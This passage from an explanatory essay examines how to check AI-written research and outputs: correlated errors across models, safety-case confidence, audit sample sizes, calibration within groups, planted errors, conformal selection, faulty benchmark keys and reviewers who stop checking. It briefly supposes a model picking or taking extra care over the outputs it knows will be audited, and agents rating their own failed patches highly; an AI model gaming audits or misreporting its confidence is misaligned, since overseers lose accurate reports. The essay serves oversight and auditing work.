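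Human judgements seem to be less alike. Kohli's comparable figures for human annotators range from 4.0 to 5.8, which fits Bowkis and colleagues' expectation that AI research will have more correlated errors than human research. The comparison favours people, though, because the correct answer was defined as whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made would count as correct.

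Flawed answer keys can also make models look more alike than they are. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that flaws in the test caused some of the agreement among 37 models on questions they all got wrong. Shared errors matter less when a question has many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that on open-ended reasoning problems, wrong answers may differ from one another while right ones match, so the most common answer can be right even if most answers are wrong. This can't happen when the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", because all wrong answers are then the same.

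All these measurements come from short questions, and nobody has measured the same thing for alignment research. They are still good evidence against treating agreement among several models as independent confirmation.

### Modelling the dependence

Engineers who certify aircraft and nuclear systems have a similar problem. They often write a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much confidence in the conclusion depends on how the supporting claims are related. The table uses three claims with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%.

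| Relationship between the claims | Overall confidence |
|---|---|
| All must be true; the worst case | 55% |
| All must be true; independent | 61% |
| Each supports the same conclusion; completely dependent | 90% |
| Each supports the same conclusion; independent | 99.7% |

Shared errors are harmful when several lines of evidence are supposed to make up for each other's weaknesses, as in the lower half of the table, but helpful when every claim has to be true. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined part of an argument that an AI system couldn't help with cyberattacks. That part had seven components, all of them necessary, so reaching 95% confidence overall required 99.3% in each, assuming they were independent. If the seven could only fail together, 95% in each would be enough.

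*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) suggests Bayesian belief networks for evidence with more complicated dependencies, and Bowkis and colleagues mention these as a possible remedy. A network is a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to the quantities that depend on it. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its causes, and software uses these tables to calculate the remaining probabilities.

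In the ten-study example, each study has two arrows pointing to it, one from the system's safety and one from the shared assumption. The network needs 42 probabilities: one for safety, one for the assumption and four for each study. Without this structure, describing every combination of safety and ten results would take 2,047 probabilities. With the example's numbers, the network would give the correct answer of 17%.

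That answer depends heavily on the 20% chance that the assumption is false. If the chance were 2%, the risk would be about 2%, and if it were 40%, about 29%. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that people can seldom give credible values for all the probabilities a network needs. They also cite a review by Graydon and Holloway of 12 earlier methods for calculating confidence in safety cases, five of them based on Bayesian networks. All 12 gave implausible results after small changes to their own examples.

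In their later work, Bloomfield and Rushby use networks mainly to explore how dependencies affect a conclusion. In one example, programmers derive both a program and the standard for judging its tests from the same specification. An error in the specification can then make the program wrong and also keep the tests from revealing the fault. With invented probabilities, an incorrect program passes its tests 33% of the time. Requiring evidence, before testing begins, that the specification is testable reduces this to 13%. The exact figures mean little, but the exercise shows that the specification is where to look for problems.

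No software can derive such a network from the safety case alone, because the case doesn't record how its claims depend on each other. Somebody has to think of the shared assumption first. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest having a different team build a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. This helps only if the second team doesn't make the same assumptions, so a second copy of the same AI agent would be a poor choice.

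### Using fewer studies

A conclusion based on three studies has fewer possible dependencies than one based on 300, and people can read all three. Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent choose the most important papers, but note that people would then have to trust its choice. Suppose the ten studies were independent and an agent presented three that favoured safety. Three favourable results would normally multiply the odds of safety by 8. But even if the system were unsafe, at least three of the ten would favour safety 83% of the time, so if the agent had looked for favourable studies, its three would multiply the odds by only 1.2.

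Even choosing studies honestly doesn't remove an assumption they share. If a study has a 99% chance of favouring safety when the system is safe and a 1% chance when it isn't, a favourable result multiplies the odds of safety by 99. If the study also has a 20% chance of resting on a false assumption that makes every system look safe, the factor is only 4.8, slightly less than for the ten weaker studies. Relying on a few decisive studies makes sense if people use the time they save to test those studies' assumptions.

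Bowkis and colleagues also propose "compactification" as an idea for future work. An agent would condense a body of research into a few new pieces that convey as much of it as possible. A second agent would read only the new pieces and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The better its predictions, the higher the score. This would make the research easier to check.

The proposed score assumes that the original conclusions are worth preserving. If all ten papers were wrong for the same reason, a condensed version that led the second agent to the same wrong conclusions would get full marks. An experiment that exposed the error could get a low score, because it would lead the agent away from those conclusions. Condensing research is therefore more useful for finding out what a collection of papers claims than for deciding whether the claims are true.

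### Using different models and methods

The more direct remedy is to base the studies on different assumptions, so that one false assumption doesn't invalidate them all. The table shows the ten studies divided into equal groups, each relying on its own assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false.

| Separate assumptions | Studies resting on each | Factor by which the odds of safety grow | Probability that the system is unsafe |
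|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 17% |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 5% |
| 5 | 2 | 98 | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 165 | 0.6% |

Splitting the ten studies between two assumptions, instead of basing them all on one, removes most of the risk without adding any studies. Researchers might, for example, run five behavioural tests and base the other five studies on the model's internal activations. The calculation holds only if the two assumptions fail independently. If the same reviewers approved all ten studies and missed the same kind of flaw in each, the studies would again share a point of failure.

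Using models from different companies is a weak way to get this variety. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies, made the same errors 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Across the six leading models tested, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07.

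| Judges | Average accuracy | Worth in independent votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89% | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 78% | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes and made the majority slightly more accurate, but the three best models did better without the others. On a second set of questions, about safety, the leading models were less accurate and the full panel of eleven did best, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three. The effective number of votes measures how much independent information a panel provides, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the accuracy of a majority vote. Adding different judges helps only if they are accurate enough.

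More sophisticated voting doesn't substitute for independent judges. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate models and statistically estimating each model's error pattern. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote chose the right answer on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

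## How would miscalibration be noticed?

Every method of combining results depends on the individual scores, and a score can be badly wrong without making the output look any different. The basic test is an audit sample, in which someone thoroughly checks outputs drawn at random and compares the share that are right with their scores.

### How many checks are enough?

Suppose auditors check *n* outputs and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. The auditors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. That limit is 3% after 100 clean checks and 1% after 300, and supporting a claim of 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000. If one of those 3,000 outputs is wrong, the limit rises to about 0.16%, and the auditors need to check more outputs to support the claim.

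The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the collection. Three thousand random checks measure calibration about as precisely for 60 million outputs as for 60,000. The time they take depends on the kind of work. A computer can test 3,000 patches in a few days, but if a mathematician needs a day to check each proof, 3,000 proofs would take about 12 working years.

Catching a score that is far too high takes fewer checks than confirming one that is accurate. Suppose outputs with a score of 99% are right only 95% of the time. If auditors check 100 of them and raise an alarm at four or more errors, they will catch the problem about 74% of the time. If the score is accurate, they will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time. The table adds a larger audit, with an alarm at eight or more errors.

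| True accuracy of outputs scored 99% | Chance of an alarm, 100 checks | Chance of an alarm, 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | 1% |
| 97% | 35% | 68% |
| 95% | 74% | 98% |

If outputs with a confidence score of 99% are actually 97% accurate, they contain three times as many errors as the score implies, yet even checking 300 of them would miss the discrepancy about a third of the time.

These figures hold only for a random sample. Users who choose which outputs to check tend to pick ones that look odd or are quick to check. In the earlier example of short and long programs, a user who checked only the short ones would estimate an error rate of 5%, when the true rate is 20%. A user who checks only suspicious-looking outputs may overestimate the error rate.

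If the model chooses which outputs are checked, it could pick the ones most likely to pass. With access to the list of outputs to be checked, it could also take more care over those. Auditors should therefore draw the sample themselves, after the outputs and scores are final.

People who check a sample of outputs have to account for every output they drew, since dropping those that are too hard to judge leaves an easier sample. When mathematicians graded 212 of Aletheia's answers to Erdős problems, they could not classify 12. The share of flawed answers could be from 65% to 70%, depending on how many of those 12 were flawed.

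### Warning signs

Some problems can be seen, or at least suspected, before an audit. If nearly every output has a score between 95% and 99%, either nearly all the outputs are right or wrong outputs are also getting high scores. A small audit can usually show which. Coding agents, for example, gave high scores to most of the failed patches they reviewed.

Good overall figures can also hide a bad subgroup. Multicalibration, or calibration within groups, requires that for every score *t* and every group *g*,

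$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{score}=t,\ \text{group}=g)=t$$

One might group outputs by field of research, kind of task or length of proof. The group that matters most is often the outputs a user chooses to act on.

*Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (Jin and Candès, 2022) gives an example from drug discovery. Only 3% of the molecules in the data were active against HIV. For each molecule, a standard method produced a set of possible labels, and these sets contained the true label 90% of the time, as intended. But most sets contained both "active" and "inactive", so they couldn't be wrong and were useless to a chemist. Among the molecules labelled only "active", about 80% were inactive.

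These figures imply that out of every 1,000 molecules, about 875 got both labels and 125 got only "active". About 100 of those 125 labels were wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, as promised, but a chemist who tested the 125 would waste four tests in five. Raising the overall accuracy to 99% still left more than 35% of the "active" labels wrong.

Supporting a claim of 99% accuracy in each of ten groups takes about 3,000 checks in total, all without errors. Auditing more groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If auditors use the 100-check alarm on 20 groups whose scores are all accurate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 31%, so they should repeat the audit in any group that triggers an alarm.

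Accuracy may also fall on newer or harder items. A team can detect this by auditing the same number of outputs every month and plotting the results by date and difficulty. Pooling a year of audits would delay the warning, because the old results would outweigh the recent ones.

Disagreement with an independent method is useful because people can spot it without knowing the right answer. Sarti and Cazals looked for implausible packing in AlphaFold's high-scoring structures, and they also compared the structures with predictions from AIUPred, a program that predicts which parts of a protein are disordered without using any information from AlphaFold. They counted the residues that AIUPred predicts are disordered but AlphaFold places in a helix or strand. At least one of the programs is probably wrong about each such residue, but the count doesn't show which.

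Auditors can focus on outputs that a second method disputes if they correct for this focus when estimating the overall error rate. Suppose a second method disagrees with 500 of 10,000 accepted outputs. The auditors check 100 of the 500 and find 40 errors, then check 100 of the other 9,500 and find one. They found errors in 20.5% of the outputs they checked, but that isn't the error rate of the collection. Applying each group's error rate to the whole group gives about 200 errors in the first and 95 in the second, or about 3% of the 10,000. Almost a third of the estimated errors are in outputs on which the two methods agreed, so checking only the disagreements would miss them.

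Finally, accepted results may fail in use, as when a programmer has to undo a patch or a chemist can't make a predicted compound. These failures give a minimum number of errors, since errors in results nobody uses go unnoticed. Calculating an error rate for each score requires a record of how many results with that score people used.

### Planting known errors

Another approach is to add errors on purpose and count how many get through. Researchers in proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, do this routinely. A mass spectrometer measures fragments of proteins, called peptides, and a search program matches each measurement to a peptide in a database. The program then reports a list of matches and estimates what share are false.

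Most peptide-matching programs estimate how many of their matches are wrong by using decoys, which are real peptides with their residues shuffled or reversed. Any match to a decoy is a mistake. If a wrong match is as likely to land on a decoy as on a real peptide, the number of decoy matches above a cutoff estimates the number of wrong matches to real peptides. In a list with 10,000 matches to real peptides and 100 to decoys, about 100 of the 10,000 would therefore be wrong, or 1%.

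The program knows which peptides are decoys, so it can misuse them, for instance by training on them. Wen, Freestone and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of false discovery rate control in tandem mass spectrometry analysis*, studied a second layer of checking called entrapment. Researchers add more false peptides to the database, with nothing to tell the program that they are false, and reveal the labels only after it has produced its list. The estimated share of false matches is

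$$\frac{N_E\,(1+1/r)}{N_T+N_E}$$

where *N_E* is the number of planted peptides on the list, *N_T* is the number of original ones, and *r* is the number of planted peptides in the database for each original one. If *r* is 1 and the list has 9,900 original peptides and 100 planted ones, the estimate is 2%. Each planted error on the list counts once for itself and once for a wrong match that probably landed on an original peptide.

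Leaving out the 1/*r* term would give 1%, which is only a lower bound. A program with a stated error rate of 1% would appear to pass even though the evidence doesn't support that rate. Several published studies made this mistake. Of the 17 that Wen and colleagues list, only three used a valid method to show that a program stayed within its stated error rate.

Wen and colleagues then tested three popular programs for data-independent acquisition, a newer type of measurement. None consistently stayed within its stated error rate across all the datasets, and they did particularly badly on single-cell data. To check entrapment itself, the researchers used a known mixture of 18 proteins and added a much larger set of castor bean peptides to the database. Any castor bean match had to be wrong, so they could count the errors directly, and the entrapment estimates agreed closely with that count.

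Planting known errors could give an upper limit on the error rate in AI-written research without anyone grading it. Suppose a scoring system accepts 5,000 of 10,000 reports. Researchers also add 100 reports with known errors, and the system accepts eight. If real errors are equally hard to spot, the system rejects 92% of wrong reports. It rejected only 5,000 of the original reports, so at most about 5,435 of the 10,000 can be wrong. It would have accepted 8% of those, or about 435, so at most 8.7% of the accepted reports are wrong. With only 100 planted errors, however, the true acceptance rate for wrong reports could be as high as 15%, which would roughly double that limit.

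The weak point is the assumption that planted errors resemble real ones, which can fail even in proteomics. *Fusion Entrapment Enables Unbiased Assessment of False Discovery Rate Control* (Yi and Fu, 2026) discusses multi-stage searches whose first stage shrinks the database. That stage may discard planted peptides more often than others, leaving too few to represent the wrong matches in the final list. A filter that removed crudely planted errors from a set of AI-written proofs would have the same effect.

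Realistic errors are harder to create for research than for peptides. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team prompts an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team tries to find them with help from other agents. This would show which kinds of error escape which kinds of review. But errors an agent hides on purpose may differ from those it makes by accident.

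### Conformal selection

Conformal selection chooses which outputs to accept and limits the average share of errors among them, even if the scores are miscalibrated. Jin and Candès introduced the method, and *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) adapted it to the outputs of AI models.

1. Experts label a random sample of outputs as right or wrong. Some of these can be used to train a score, but the rest, the calibration sample, must play no part in the training.

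2. The same score ranks the calibration sample and the new outputs. Only the order matters, so a model that says "99%" when it should say "80%" does no harm if its ranking is good.

3. Each new output *j* gets a p-value, which is low when few wrong outputs in the calibration sample score as high as it does:

$$p_j = \frac{1 + \text{number of wrong calibration outputs scoring at least as high as } j}{n+1}$$

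Here *n* is the size of the whole calibration sample, including the outputs that are right.

4. The user chooses a target error rate *α*. The procedure puts the *m* new outputs in order of p-value, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th smallest p-value is at most *αk*/*m*, and accepts the first *k* outputs.

Suppose there are 999 calibration outputs and 10,000 new ones, and the target is 5%. The table shows four possible cutoffs.

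| Lowest score accepted | New outputs accepted | Wrong calibration outputs at or above it | p-value at the cutoff | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 3,000 | 4 | 0.005 | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 5,000 | 19 | 0.020 | 4.0% |
| 0.85 | 6,000 | 31 | 0.032 | 5.3% |
| 0.80 | 7,000 | 49 | 0.050 | 7.1% |

At a cutoff of 0.90, the p-value of 0.020 means that about 2% of all outputs, or 200 of the 10,000, are both wrong and above the cutoff. Since 5,000 outputs are above it, about 4% of them are wrong, which meets the target. A cutoff of 0.85 does not meet the target, so the procedure, which tries every possible cutoff, would choose one between 0.85 and 0.90.

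If the score is bad at telling correct outputs from wrong ones, the procedure accepts fewer outputs, but the limit on errors still holds. If the score were no better than guessing and 20% of the outputs were wrong, about 20% of those above any cutoff would be wrong, and the procedure would usually accept nothing.

The limit applies to the average error rate over many uses, counting an empty selection as having no errors. A procedure that accepted nothing in nine batches out of ten, and a set that was half wrong in the tenth, would still have an average error rate of 5%. The limit also applies to the accepted set as a whole, so errors could be concentrated in one subgroup. Strict targets require large samples, as in an ordinary audit. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so accepting half of the outputs with a target of 0.1% requires a calibration sample of at least 1,999.

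The main assumption is that the calibration outputs and the new ones are exchangeable, meaning that only chance determined which outputs were used for calibration. Jin and Candès show that drawing the calibration sample at random from a fixed collection satisfies this assumption. A laboratory can test randomly chosen molecules from its library and apply the method to the rest. A team with 10,000 AI-written reports can do the same by auditing a random sample of them. The limit may not hold if the team reuses last year's labels for a new model or applies labels from easy problems to hard ones.

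Tests on AI outputs have gone well under these conditions. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) reports error rates consistently below the target for AI-generated labels and open-ended answers, while the method still accepted many correct outputs. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* (2025) extends the approach to a continuous stream of language-model answers.

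These guarantees apply only to the labels, which may be wrong. In their question-answering tests, Gui and colleagues counted an answer as right if it scored at least 0.3 on a measure of shared wording with a reference answer. The procedure limits how many accepted answers fail that test, but a false answer can pass it by sharing most of its words with a true one.

### When the labels are wrong

Suppose a model gives a large set of outputs a score of 0.95, but only 85% are right. Auditors notice errors in 5% of the outputs and miss errors in the other 10%. They therefore label 95% as right, so the outputs fall on the diagonal of the reliability diagram and the measured expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. The true gap between score and accuracy is ten percentage points. Checking more outputs doesn't reveal it, because the auditors will keep missing the same kind of error. Conformal selection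 based on the auditors' labels would also treat those errors as correct outputs.

Miscalibration can go unnoticed whenever the auditors share a blind spot with the model, for instance because they are similar models. Training on the auditors' labels makes this more likely, because it rewards the model for stating 95% confidence when the auditors accept 95% of such results, even if fewer are correct.

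Reference answers can be wrong even for problems with definite solutions. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Each had a numerical answer that was hard to guess, and the team compared the agents' answers with the experts' own solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the best of five agents, got 49 right when it could search the web. At first it seemed to have made several more mistakes, but consultation with the experts revealed subtle errors in the original solutions. Astra's answer agreed with the corrected solution in every case.

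Errors in a benchmark's answer key make a model look more overconfident than it is, as on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a model solves 49 of 50 problems correctly, but the key is wrong for five of those 49. The model then appears to get 44 right, or 88%, and a stated confidence of 98% looks ten points too high.

Chandra and colleagues found these errors because Astra's answers differed from the experts'. They re-examined only the answers that looked wrong, so if Astra and an expert had made the same mistake, nobody would have noticed. Two people or programs working independently are unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance, but some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, so their mistakes may not have been fully independent of the agents'. After the final runs, the team also found two questions that did not fully specify which conventions to use, and it adjusted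 the grading to allow for both.

Faulty labels are common in physics benchmarks. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists examine 308 apparent model errors from six benchmarks. Only 19 (6%) were real errors. In 194 cases (63%) the question or reference answer was faulty, and in the other 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer. One automatic grader gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

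On four of the benchmarks, the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had apparently failed every time, so the 63% is weak evidence of how common faulty questions are overall. But on CMT-Benchmark they checked all 50 questions and found faults in 30. Correcting these raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 61.0% to 87.2%. If a model with the same results had claimed 80% confidence in every answer, it would have looked 19 points overconfident before the corrections and 7 points underconfident after them.

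Reviewing only the answers marked wrong can raise a model's score but not lower it. To find answers wrongly marked right, auditors need to recheck a random sample of the "right" answers in much more depth. If 300 such checks find no mislabelled answers, then by the same 3/*n* rule, fewer than about 1% of the "right" labels have errors that the deeper check could detect.

Researchers can plant errors to estimate how many the auditors miss. In the example with a score of 0.95, suppose auditors find only a third of the planted errors. If the real errors are equally hard to find, the 5% they noticed implies a true error rate of about 15%. But the planted errors have to include the kinds that auditors miss, which is difficult if nobody knows what those are.

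Evidence that doesn't depend on the judges' opinion is especially valuable. A laboratory can test a prediction, a proof checker can test an argument, and a second team can do a calculation by a different method. If two accepted results contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if every judge approved both. For fuzzy research tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents the notes and code from a finished project that is too recent to be in their training data, then comparing how well they and human researchers continue it. The project's known outcome provides a standard independent of the agents' reviewers, though a finished project may be a poor guide to research that nobody has managed to do.

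### How readily people stop checking

An audit also depends on how carefully people check the outputs. The better a system is, the more correct outputs auditors have to read for each error they find, which makes it easier to stop looking carefully.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking a system's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes had a silent defect that passed the automatic checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, even when highly confident in their judgement. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the problem,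 and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

Reviewers on real projects seem to become more lenient toward AI-written code with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 11,429 reviews of AI-written code changes by 400 people. The approval rate was 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest reviews and 42.4% in their latest, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. The rise was smaller between the earlier and later parts of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

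The agents may also have improved, in which case approving more of their work would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues couldn't rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. They consider the drop in comments a sign that people were inspecting the code less, but better code would also need fewer comments. A second study, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), also found that reviewers' behaviour changed over time, but it didn't find the expected decline in the language of their comments.

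Experiments can separate these explanations because the researchers know which outputs are wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed an AI system's suggested annotations. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude towards AI. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a study of AI-assisted programming, even an experienced developer decided against a careful review because of a confidently worded summary.

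Inattentive auditors are less likely to detect miscalibration. Suppose outputs scored 99% are really 95% right, but tired auditors catch only 60% of the errors. They will see an error rate of 3%, and their chance of raising an alarm after 100 checks falls from 74% to 35%. Hiding the scores and the model's own summary from the auditors would remove two reasons to relax. Planting errors among the outputs would measure how many the auditors catch and give them more to find. Yu and colleagues also recommend rotating reviewers and having a second person check when one reviewer approves a long run of changes.
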